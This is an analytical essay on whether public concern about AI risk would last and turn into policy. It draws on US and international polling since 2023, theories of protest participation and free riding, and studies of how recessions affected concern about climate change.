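# Public support for AI risk advocacy: whether it lasts, and what small protest groups can do with it

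## From worry to policy: the steps and the terms

AI risk advocacy is organised effort to get governments or companies to limit dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the danger that humans lose control of the systems they build. Advocates range from specialists who draft legislation to protesters who go on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. The public seems to agree with them, since most survey respondents say they worry about AI and want governments to regulate it. But very few of them have joined a march, given money or changed their vote over AI. Surveys alone cannot show whether the worry would last through a recession or, if it did, whether it would lead a government to act.

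AI risk advocates became widely visible in 2023. In March, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The first protest groups, including PauseAI, formed around the same time to campaign for a pause, meaning a halt to training more capable AI systems until developers meet stated conditions. Advocates have since disagreed about method. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts that most of the earlier work was an "inside game", carried out by researchers with jobs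 at AI companies, ministries and think tanks. Those who want to mobilise the public reply that companies can use friendly insiders as cover, and that the industry now spends heavily on elections (one network of campaign funds started in 2025 with more than $100 million). Sceptics such as the writer Anton Leicht expect a mass movement to reduce the subject to slogans and push unworkable proposals. Such a movement barely exists so far. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, wrote in 2025 in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that protests over AI had stayed scattered and local, and that most people were more infatuated with the technology than afraid of it.

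### The chain from concern to policy

Several steps lie between a worried public and a new law, and support can shrink at each one. Dana, an imagined citizen, teaches at a primary school and votes in most elections.

Concern is what people express when asked whether a risk worries them. Priority, which political scientists call salience, is how high they rank an issue against others when they must choose. Suppose a pollster asks Dana whether AI worries her, and she says it does, very much. She has expressed concern, though she may not have thought about AI all week. When the pollster then asks her to name the most important problem facing the country, she says the cost of housing. She is still as worried about AI as she was a minute ago, but it is a lower priority for her than housing.

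Suppose AI does stand near the top of Dana's list. The next step is willingness to make sacrifices. A strict rule might delay a medical tool she wants her doctor to have, and the candidate who favours the rule may belong to the party she has always voted against. If she accepts all that, she still has to act. The march is on a Saturday, three hours away, and none of her friends is going. If she goes anyway, the march has to put pressure on someone with the power to decide, but her representative may hold a safe seat or expect Dana to vote as she always has. The last step is policy. Even if the representative is persuaded, she has only one vote, and the bill can die in committee.

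The losses at each step multiply, so if half of all worried people gave the issue priority, half of those would make sacrifices for it, and half of those acted, about 12 in every 100 worried people would act. Real campaigns have done worse. Klandermans and Oegema, two Dutch social scientists, studied the campaign against deploying cruise missiles in the Netherlands in the 1980s. *Micromobilization*, a teaching chapter on how people join movements, reports that 74 percent of their respondents opposed the missiles and 4 percent, or roughly one opponent in eighteen, went to a large demonstration against them.

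Klandermans and Oegema divided the process of joining the demonstration into four stages. A person has to sympathise with the movement, come within reach of its recruiters, become motivated to go, and then get past practical barriers such as illness or work. An organisation that fails at one stage gains little by working harder on another. More leaflets about missiles (or about AI) do not help somebody who already agrees but has no one to travel with. The Dutch marchers were motivated to go even though they did not expect to stop the missiles. They thought they could push their government to work against the nuclear arms race.

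Acts that take little effort lose people too. *Micromobilization* also summarises a later study of a petition against the same missiles, in which 18.2 percent of those who at first intended to sign had changed their minds some months later, and 14.8 percent of the rest never signed. In total, about three in ten of those who had intended to sign did not. Part of the reason was weak commitment, and part was that the people who dropped out tended to lack support from those around them or to know no one who had signed.

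The chain is a simplification that can mislead in two ways. First, influence does not have to pass through every step in order. Insiders sometimes win a rule without public support, and a protest can affect earlier steps by making people worry about something they had ignored. Second, a movement can succeed with low turnout. Hartford (2011), in *Working the 5-95 Split*, an essay on the US civil rights movement, estimates that under 10 percent of Black people took part directly in the voting rights campaign at Selma, and credits the campaign's success to the great majority who supported the activists. But that majority also kept to an economic boycott, so its support required some sacrifice.

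### Why people who agree stay at home

Dana has another reason to miss the march, one that would hold even if she cared a great deal. The economist Mancur Olson described it in 1965, and *Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015) explains it using the example of a law against pollution. Such a law is a collective good, which means that once it exists, everyone benefits from it, including people who did nothing to get it. A person who considers only her own gains and losses will therefore leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

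The reasoning fits in one line. Let *b* be what the policy is worth to Dana, *p* the amount by which her own presence raises the chance of getting it, and *c* what the day costs her. On this view she goes only if

*p* × *b* > *c*.

If the policy is worth $20,000 to her and her presence raises its chances by one in a million, *p* × *b* is two cents, which is less than the bus fare. Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a benefit that only participants receive. If *s* is the value of that benefit, the condition becomes *p* × *b* + *s* > *c*. The incentive can be a T-shirt, a concert, the company of friends or the satisfaction of doing right. *Micromobilization* rates the last two above material rewards. Protection from an AI catastrophe is close to a pure collective good, because a rule that prevented the catastrophe would protect even people in other countries who had never heard of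 the rule.

Klandermans accepts that the argument explains why so many people stay away, but thinks it does badly at explaining why anyone takes part. Somebody has to pay for the selective incentives, and raising that money is itself a collective good with the same problem. Olson also pictured people deciding alone, whereas they consult friends, feel loyalty to groups and keep promises. Long-term activists often know they are giving everyone else a free ride, and carry on because they believe nobody else will do the work. Expectations also affect turnout, because people who expect a tiny crowd see no point in joining it, and if enough of them stay away, few people will come.

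Evidence from Three Mile Island suggests that free riding in Olson's strict sense explains only a small part of why supporters don't take part. After the 1979 accident at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, residents formed an organisation to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Of the residents who agreed with these aims, 13 percent took part. *Micromobilization* lists the reasons the other 87 percent gave. Of these, 26 percent did not know the organisation existed, 8 percent said no one had invited them, 18 percent cited family and personal matters, and 7 percent cited economic pressures. Only 5 percent said that others could do the job, though the true figure could be higher because people may be reluctant to admit this. Still, organisers can do something about the third of non-participants who never had an effective invitation.

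### Low-cost and committed support

Low-cost support is support that lasts only while nothing is required of the supporter. It can also be called convenience-based support, though that isn't a standard research term. Committed support is support that a person shows by repeatedly giving up time, money or votes, or taking legal risks. Klandermans cites surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 in which 25 to 26 percent of people had signed a petition in the past year, 17 to 18 percent had boycotted a product, and 6 to 7 percent had joined a lawful demonstration. Participation falls as actions become more demanding, with no obvious point that separates low-cost supporters from committed ones. The same person can also be a committed supporter on abortion and a low-cost supporter on AI.

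Nobody has studied "convenience-based" support under that name, so the evidence has to come from related concepts. One is attitude strength, or how firmly a person holds an opinion. In *Government policy and citizen passion*, Krosnick (1990) studied Americans who said a policy question mattered to them personally. They thought about it often, saw larger differences between presidential candidates on it, and used it to choose between them. Their opinions also resisted change and stayed stable for long periods. This suggests that, among people worried about AI, those who attach little personal importance to the issue are the most likely to change their opinions.

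Surveys can measure how strongly people hold an opinion, but reporting a strong opinion takes little effort. According to Stanford University's *Attitude Strength*, the share of Americans with very or extremely strong opinions on global warming was 41 percent in 2010, 54 percent in 2018 and 48 percent in 2024. That is far more people than have ever marched about it, and some of those with strong opinions may oppose any action.

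An issue public is the group of people who care intensely about one question. Anand and Krosnick (2003), in *The Impact of Attitudes toward Foreign Policy Goals on Public Preferences*, contrast this idea with the older one of an "attentive public", an elite that follows the news closely and so has views on everything. They argue that real engagement with an issue takes constant attention, and that few people can manage it for more than a handful of issues. Self-interest, loyalty to a group or a cherished value brings people into an issue public more than news stories do. If that is right, heavy press coverage of AI could raise concern across the population but add rather few people to the issue public. Later studies have disagreed on whether people give more weight to the issues they call important when they vote, so it is less certain how much issue publics matter in elections.

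A third neighbouring concept is high-cost activism. Researchers separate cost, which is time and money, from risk, which includes arrest, injury and the disapproval of others. People usually begin with safe activities such as meetings and move on to risky ones. They need conviction and also lives that leave them free to take part. *Micromobilization* reports that among the volunteers who went to Mississippi in 1964 to register Black voters in the Freedom Summer campaign, under 10 percent were married, 2 percent were parents and 22 percent had full-time jobs (mostly as teachers, who were on summer break). Beliefs about politics also affect which kind of action people choose. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) reports that petitions and lawful demonstrations attract people who feel able to change things, while rule-breaking protest tends to attract people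 who feel less able to. The members of a group that blockades an office may therefore differ from petition signers in outlook as well as in dedication.

### What "lasting" and "influence" can mean

The claim that public support for AI risk advocacy will last can mean three things. It can mean that concern lasts, so that as many people say they are worried in five years as today. It can mean that priority lasts, so that AI keeps its place when people rank it against jobs or prices. Or it can mean that people keep acting. In a recession, concern could survive while priority collapsed, because people could be as worried about AI as ever but much more worried about their jobs. Action could outlast both for a while if a small core of people stayed involved. Staying involved depends on more than having once taken part. Research on the Freedom Summer volunteers found that past membership of movement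 organisations was associated with later involvement only among people who had come to see activism as part of who they were and had friends who reinforced it.

The term "influence" is just as ambiguous. It can mean winning media attention, shifting public opinion, changing a decision-maker's position, or getting a rule adopted and kept. *When Are Social Protests Effective?* (Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the disagreement among researchers to this ambiguity, since some studies measure whether a protest led people to support or join it and others measure whether it advanced a policy. The paper's "policy change" category also includes both studies of enacted policy and studies of whether the public came to favour a policy. The second kind measures only opinion, which a legislature can ignore.

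A changed position does not always produce a rule, either. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone warfare, after employees protested, but its withdrawal did not bind other companies. Rules can also be short-lived. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which Transformer counts among the successes of the inside game, required no vote in Congress, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

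## How public concern about AI has moved since 2023

In the United States, the few pollsters who have repeated the same question with similar samples since 2023 have mostly found that concern about AI rose modestly or held steady. Most of the many other AI polls from this period cannot show whether opinion changed, because their wording or samples differ. For example, the share of people who are "very worried" will differ from the share who are "more concerned than excited", even if both questions go to the same people on the same day.

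### Questions repeated in the same words

Polling for Fox News shows the clearest increase. In December 2025, 63 percent of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. A poll of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the earlier poll was about as large, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or a little over 4 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The rise was largest among voters under 30 and among liberals, at 13 points each, but these groups are small, so their figures are much less certain.

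Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* suggests that worry about AI rose mostly before mid-2024. The research organisation compared surveys from April 2023, June 2023, mid-2024 and early 2025, the last with about 5,600 adults. For each pair, it estimated the chance that someone in the later survey would be more worried than someone in the earlier one, so 50 percent means no change. The estimate was 59 percent between April 2023 and early 2025, a modest but reliable increase, and 51 percent between mid-2024 and early 2025, almost no change.

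Rethink Priorities also found far less worry than Fox News did. In early 2025, 37 percent of adults worried only a little about AI's impact and 19 percent did not worry at all. The samples and dates differ, but part of the gap is probably because Rethink Priorities asked how much people worry in their daily lives. Someone like Dana could tell Fox News she is very worried and tell Rethink Priorities she worries only a little.

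Pew Research Center's US series has the longest run. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 50 percent in 2025. Concern on this question has been level since 2023, so comparing only the 2021 and 2025 figures would wrongly suggest that it is still rising.

Reuters and Ipsos asked specifically about losing control of AI, which none of these questions did. In October 2026 they found that 62 percent of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025.

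The polling company YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a September poll for The Economist, gives a different picture of 2026 from Reuters. A year earlier, according to a summary by the Longterm Wiki, YouGov had found 43 percent of Americans worried that AI could contribute to human extinction and 47 percent expecting its overall effect on society to be negative, which was already an increase. YouGov and Reuters could both be right, because the share of people who accept that a danger exists can level off while those who accept it come to think it more serious.

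Concern can also rise without the public turning against AI. *Insights Report 2025* (2025), from the AI policy organisation Fathom, found that the share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose from 30 to 33 percent in a year, while the share who were mainly excited rose from 32 to 36 percent. The share who felt both equally fell from 34 to 27 percent.

Outside the United States, opinion has often become more optimistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Ipsos surveys in 30 countries, shows that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Even so, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, found more people concerned than excited about the use of AI.

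### Where American opinion stood in autumn 2026

Two national polls from the end of September 2026 provide more recent results, though most of their questions have no earlier results for comparison. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the survey, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

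Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Of all respondents, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent only somewhat concerned. Asked which of two dangers worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Advocates who stress the loss of human control are therefore describing a danger that most Americans take seriously but that only a third consider the greater of the two.

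Nearer harms weigh heavily when people think about AI in general. In an April 2026 poll for Fox News, 63 percent of registered voters thought AI hurt people's privacy and 56 percent thought it hurt job creation, while only 30 percent thought it hurt their own lives. People outside the United States also worry about losing control of AI. According to GZERO Media (2026), loss of control, job losses, and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears in an international poll by the research firm Public First in June.

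Separate polls are weak evidence of a trend in public concern about AI when their questions differ. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published by Rethink Priorities in 2023, cites an earlier survey in which 48 percent leaned towards expecting more good than harm from AI and 31 percent towards more harm. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 percent expected the reverse. Opinion may have reversed in three years, but Rethink Priorities had asked about AI's effects in general and Quinnipiac about daily life, and nobody knows how much of the difference this explains. Answers to Quinnipiac's question hardly changed between March and September 2026.

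### The reported fall in concern about loss of control

Some people in debates among AI safety advocates claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. They attribute the figure to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to engage the public on AI. If the drop were real, it would contradict most of the evidence above and suggest that warnings about catastrophe had backfired.

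Seismic's own publications do not support the reported fall from 67 to 36 percent. The report usually meant is Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), and its press release lists findings on jobs, relationships and regulation without mentioning any such fall. Seismic also described the public as close to mobilising, which would be odd if fear had just halved. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Seismic staff and others, puts concern about loss of control at around 60 percent and calls it steady. The paper does not use the reported fall, although it would have been the best evidence for its argument that warnings of extinction fail to move the public.

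The survey's design is another reason for doubt. Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single round of interviews cannot show a change over two years, so the starting figure would have to come from another survey with its own wording and sample. Even a small difference in what counts as concern can produce a gap of this size. For example, comparing the 73 percent in Quinnipiac's headline with the 38 percent who were very concerned would show a 35-point fall within a single poll. A similar mismatch could explain the Seismic figure, but whether it does is unknown.

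The claim that concern held steady is also open to criticism. Trippenbach and colleagues cite different polls in support, including one by the British government in 2023, and acknowledge that other surveys found declining concern about AI's harms. The Reuters/Ipsos series would settle the matter if it had used the same wording since 2023, but its comparison starts in August 2025. The closest test comes from Rethink Priorities, which asked respondents in mid-2024 and again in early 2025 whether they agreed with a statement about severe dangers from AI. Average agreement was 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3 and had barely changed. If fear of losing control had been halving over those years, some of the fall should have appeared there. Seismic's figure and the other polls therefore probably don't really conflict, and the fall from 67 to 36 percent should not be used as evidence until someone produces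 two matching questions.

### Concern without priority

AI ranks much lower when people compare it with other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in Seismic's five-country survey, people who had not been prompted about AI rated it less important than problems including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked directly, 57 percent of the same people were worried about what AI would do to jobs, and 60 percent about what it would do to human relationships.

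The priority Americans give AI seems to be rising, and faster than their concern about it. In polling by Navigator, a Democratic-leaning research project, the share naming AI as a priority rose from 7 to 21 percent, while answers to broad questions about worry moved by a few points. About four in five people still did not name AI. These results depend heavily on question format, since people are more likely to name AI when they can choose several issues from a list than when they have to think of a single problem unaided.

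A poll question can also make AI look like a priority if it doesn't ask people to rank AI against other problems. In 2023 Rethink Priorities showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's statement, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 59 percent agreed with it. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the comments of those who disagreed. The most common objection, from 36 percent of them, was that other problems mattered more, and climate change came up often. Another 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought it was not a threat yet. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Some of these people might still support rules for AI, because they objected to the comparison.

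How much priority people give AI also depends on which part of the subject they have in mind. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction came last of six themes. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even a message that finishes last might persuade people who saw nothing else. The test also didn't measure whether people would act on the messages they found compelling. But the ranking fits with Google searches for AI regulation, which stayed close to zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

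This makes the rise in Navigator's series harder to interpret. Some of the people who now name AI as a priority may be thinking of their jobs or their children. They could support a law on chatbots for teenagers and have no opinion about a pause.

### When safety competes with other goals

Support for regulation is nearly universal when the question includes no drawback. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91 percent considered it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Questions that include a drawback are a better test of support. When Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 86 percent were still in favour. Given four options on the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to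 slow down.

These results are weak evidence that people would make sacrifices, because "even if it slows AI down" is a drawback only to people who want AI to move quickly. Most Americans think it is already moving too fast, so a delay is another reason for their support.

Competition with China is a harder test of support for caution, because it gives people a reason to fear delay. When Fox News asked voters to choose in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group chose caution. Still, it is easy to agree with "careful" development, and voters do see a benefit they could lose. In the April poll for Fox News, competitiveness with other countries was the only area in which more people thought AI helped (38 percent) than hurt (32 percent).

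An experiment can separate these goals better than a single question. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

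Proposals that favoured safety won 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation (roughly 56 percent against 44). This gap was about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference appeared in all three settings tested (the workplace, policing and warfare) and was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally.

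The preference for safety was largest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology. Well-educated, high-earning professionals and managers also favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, and they resemble policymakers more closely than the average respondent does.

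Safety's 12-point lead is real but far from the 86 percent in the Quinnipiac poll. The experiment made participants weigh safety against innovation, and a large minority of their choices favored innovation. But innovation is an abstract alternative, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell participants that the safer proposal would mean lower wages, a more expensive product or a longer wait for a medical tool.

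### The gap between the parties

Democrats were more alarmed about AI than Republicans by autumn 2026. YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered its risks very serious. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too quickly, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying so. Independents' views do not always fall between those of the two parties. In the April 2026 poll for Fox News, 64 percent of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, slightly more than the 61 percent of Democrats who did, while 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable one.

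It is much less certain whether the gap between Democrats and Republicans is widening. The best evidence is Fox News's two-year comparison, in which worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents but by only 7 among voters overall. Unless the make-up of the electorate changed a great deal, worry must have risen by less than 7 points among Republicans, and the gap must have grown. But if each party accounts for around 400 of the 1,001 voters, a widening of a few points could easily be noise, because the margin of error on a change in the gap combines the errors of four figures and is nearly 10 points.

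Some researchers have found no party gap. *What's scaring people about AI*, a study by Travis M. published by the website Clearer Thinking, used data from October 2025 and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among the 16 worries, but an overall score can hide political differences on individual worries. In the seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left-right ideology did not affect preferences over how to regulate AI. However, ideology differs from party loyalty, and an average across seven countries may not reflect Americans' views.

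Democrats and Republicans share several goals for AI policy, even though they judge the present differently. AP-NORC found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on environmental harm and on competition with other countries. Complaints about the current pace may partly reflect views of who is in charge, since a Republican president sets federal AI policy and only 31 percent of adults approved of how he was handling it.

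Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21 percent said the Republicans and 39 percent said neither. In the April poll for Fox News, almost everyone picked a party, and the Democrats led by 51 percent to 46, within the margin of error. Many voters therefore have no party position on AI to follow, and their views could change quickly if party leaders took opposing sides, as they did on climate change.

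## What recessions did to concern about climate change

Climate change is the best-studied example of a large, slow danger that people already worried about when a recession began. In April 2008, 71 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence the earth was warming. By October 2009, 57 percent said so, and the share who thought climate change was a very serious problem had fallen from 44 to 35 percent. The worst of the Great Recession, which had begun at the end of 2007, came during those eighteen months. Kahn and Kotchen (2010) argued in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* that unemployment had reduced concern. Others have since attributed the drop to politicians, the news or the weather.

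Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up different measures. Concern and priority can move separately, as they did for Dana when she worried about AI but named housing as the country's main problem. Many climate surveys also measure belief, meaning whether a person thinks the planet is warming. A recession could make climate change a lower priority for someone who still believes the planet is warming.

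### Two reasons to expect a fall

Elke Weber, a psychologist at Princeton, developed the best-known account of crowding out. She argues that people have a finite pool of worry, so a new threat leaves less worry for an old one. People can hear less about the old threat, think about it less and fear it less without changing their minds about it. News coverage probably speeds this up. Kahn and Kotchen counted minutes on five American television networks and found that global warming and unemployment received about the same coverage until November 2007. After that, coverage of warming dropped, apart from a spike during the Copenhagen climate summit at the end of 2009, while unemployment received far more time from autumn 2008. But newspaper stories about warming had been declining since the start of 2007, before the recession, so editors may have been losing interest anyway.

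The other account treats environmental protection as a luxury good, which people want more of once their incomes are secure. It draws on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which food, shelter and safety come before wider concerns. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart added that people form their basic values before adulthood, and that a recession weakens those values only temporarily. *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2016) contrasts this account with the view that environmental attitudes develop largely independently of the economy.

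If the luxury account is right, concern should fall most among people who lose jobs or income. Crowding out can affect anyone who watches the news, including a pensioner whose income has not changed. Neither account explains well why people would stop believing that the planet is warming. The American research institute Resources for the Future (2020) suggests that people may deny the problem to justify supporting less action on it.

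Comparisons between countries offer little support for the luxury account. Resources for the Future cites a study of 46 countries in which people in richer countries were less likely to call global warming a serious problem, and a study of 47 countries in which national income made no difference. But these studies compare rich countries with poor ones, and a sudden loss of security could still reduce concern within a country.

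### Searches, surveys and California counties

Kahn and Kotchen looked for an effect in three places. They began with weekly Google searches in each US state from January 2004 to February 2010, and estimated the equation

searches = *β* × unemployment rate + state constant + month constant + error.

The state constant accounts for lasting differences between states such as Vermont and Texas. The month constant accounts for anything that affected the whole country at once, such as Al Gore's Nobel Prize in 2007. The coefficient *β* then shows whether searches fell further in states where unemployment rose further.

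Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a drop of 0.052 standard deviations in searches for "global warming" and a rise of 0.060 in searches for "unemployment". (A standard deviation is the typical size of a series' swings around its average.) If unemployment rose by 5 points more in one state than elsewhere, searches there for global warming would fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The drop was larger in states that leaned Democratic. By Kahn and Kotchen's coefficients, it disappears in states where John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, won about 41 percent of the vote in 2004, perhaps because Republicans had less concern to lose. Searches measure attention rather than concern, since someone may look up global warming out of fear or to find arguments against it.

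Kahn and Kotchen measured opinions with two national surveys by Yale University, one of 2,189 adults in October 2008 and one of 1,001 different adults around the start of 2010. For each extra percentage point of unemployment in their state, people were 3.4 percentage points less likely to think global warming was happening. They also wanted the United States to do less about it and supported regulating carbon dioxide less.

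Those numbers are suspiciously large. Average unemployment rose by 3.6 points between the two surveys, so the estimate implies a fall in belief of about 12 points, nearly all of the fall that Pew had found. The survey equation has no equivalent of the month constant, so its estimate for unemployment includes the effects of everything else that changed between late 2008 and the start of 2010, such as "Climategate", the release in November 2009 of hacked emails between climate scientists. When Kahn and Kotchen added a term for the second survey, the effect of unemployment stayed negative but was no longer statistically significant, so it could have been chance. They attributed this to unemployment having risen by similar amounts in most states, which left little variation to analyze. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the two surveys cannot separate the effect of the recession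 from that of the other news of 2009.

The third source comes closest to measuring priority. In eleven surveys during 2008 and 2009, the Public Policy Institute of California asked residents which issue was the most important facing the state. Kahn and Kotchen matched 22,983 answers to the unemployment rate in each person's county. The table gives the shares their model predicts at the average unemployment rate and at a rate about 3 percentage points higher.

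| Most important issue | Unemployment at 8.8% | Unemployment at 12.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 33.1% | 36.0% |
| Jobs | 9.8% | 13.2% |
| Education | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Immigration | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Health | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Environment | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The share of respondents naming the environment fell by half, the largest proportional loss, but the shares for education, immigration and health each fell by more than a quarter, so the recession did not affect the environment alone. These declines are partly a result of the question, which let people name only one issue, so any gain for jobs had to reduce the share for other issues. The environment also started so low that halving its share was a drop of less than one percentage point. As in the national surveys, the effect of unemployment was no longer statistically significant once Kahn and Kotchen controlled for changes common to all counties.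 Only their Google analysis still finds an effect with that control, and it measures attention.

In 2012, the political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal made a broader case, using European surveys and decades of American polling that covered more than one downturn. According to Kenny (2019), *Economic conditions and support for the prioritisation of environmental protection*, they found that belief in climate change fell in Europe as unemployment rose. They preferred unemployment to economic growth as a measure because jobs matter so much to a household's welfare, while much of the benefit of growth goes to a small part of the population. The long American record helps because other events could explain a fall in concern during a single recession. The European data help because American party politics cannot explain a fall in Europe. However, the polls interviewed different people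 each time.

Scruggs later told E&E News that the environment tends to be "a fair-weather friend" (*Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*). According to the same article, the polling company Gallup found in 2008 that most Americans no longer put environmental protection ahead of economic growth.

### Why following the same people can change the answer

Most of these studies compare averages, so they show that average belief was low when or where unemployment was high, but not that the people who suffered economically were the ones who changed their minds. A panel survey can show this because it interviews the same people more than once.

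Suppose that 70 people in a town of 100 believe in global warming before a recession and 60 believe in it afterwards, while 20 people lose their jobs. Judging by the averages, unemployment seems to have reduced belief. But suppose a researcher traces the ten who stopped believing and finds that two had lost their jobs and eight had not. That is 10 percent of the people who lost jobs and 10 percent of those who didn't, so losing a job made no difference and something else must have changed their minds. A panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once, also compares each person with herself, so her schooling or upbringing, which did not change between interviews, cannot produce a false result.

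Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed people in the United States in October 2008, interviewed 1,043 of them again in 2011, and combined their answers about their own finances with data on jobs and house prices where they lived. People whose finances or local economies had worsened were not noticeably more likely to stop believing in climate change or to give it less priority. About half of the original respondents had dropped out by 2011, but Mildenberger and Leiserowitz checked for this and reached the same result.

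The contrast is sharper in New Zealand, where Kenny (2017), in *Environmental protection preferences under strain*, analysed the answers of 623 voters to the same question in 2002, 2005 and 2008. Voters placed themselves on a seven-point scale between safeguarding incomes and protecting the environment even if that meant considerably lower incomes. The share leaning towards the environment rose from 38 to 49 percent between 2002 and 2005, while the economy was booming. By late 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, 45 percent leaned towards incomes, two and a half times as many as in 2005. Judging by these averages alone, the recession seems to have shifted voters' priorities from the environment to incomes.

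But people whose household finances had worsened were no more likely than everyone else to have moved away from favouring the environment. Those who had become gloomier about the national economy were only 3 percentage points more likely to have done so, and neither factor had a significant effect in the full statistical analysis. A labelling mistake in the 2002 and 2005 questionnaires may have added some error, although the answers matched other signs of environmental commitment, such as membership of a green organisation.

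Kenny acknowledges a gap in this argument, which is that comparing people with each other cannot reveal an effect that is the same for everyone. If months of frightening economic news made everyone in the town of 100 stop thinking about the environment, the unemployed and the employed would change by the same amount, and the researcher would find no difference between them. Almost 90 percent of the New Zealanders thought the economy had got worse in 2008, which left few people to compare them with. The two panels are therefore evidence against the luxury account, which predicts that the people who lost most would change most, but they are much weaker evidence against crowding out.

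A later panel study, *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?* (Meyer 2022), did find an effect among Americans in the years after the Great Recession. Each percentage-point rise in local unemployment made people in the labour force three to five percentage points less likely to believe that climate change is real and requires action, which is close to Kahn and Kotchen's estimate. Retired people and students, who had less to lose in a weak job market, showed little change.

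It isn't clear why the two American panels produced different results. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz had a fairly small sample, and an effect confined to workers would be harder to see in an average over everyone. Meyer's measure also combines belief with a demand for action, and unemployment may affect mainly the demand for action. Another puzzle is that, according to Resources for the Future, unemployed Americans in Kahn and Kotchen's survey data were as likely as employed ones to believe in global warming and to support action against it. People may respond more to the risk of losing a job, or to seeing neighbours lose theirs, than to being unemployed, but none of these studies tested that directly.

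### Party cues and cool weather

Mildenberger and Leiserowitz think politicians changed people's minds. Few voters read climate science, so many take cues from leaders they trust, and when a leader stops treating warming as a problem, followers feel free to do the same. NCEL's *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, a summary for state legislators, reports the main evidence, which is that shifts in people's beliefs between 2008 and 2011 closely tracked changes in the environmental voting record of their own representative in Congress.

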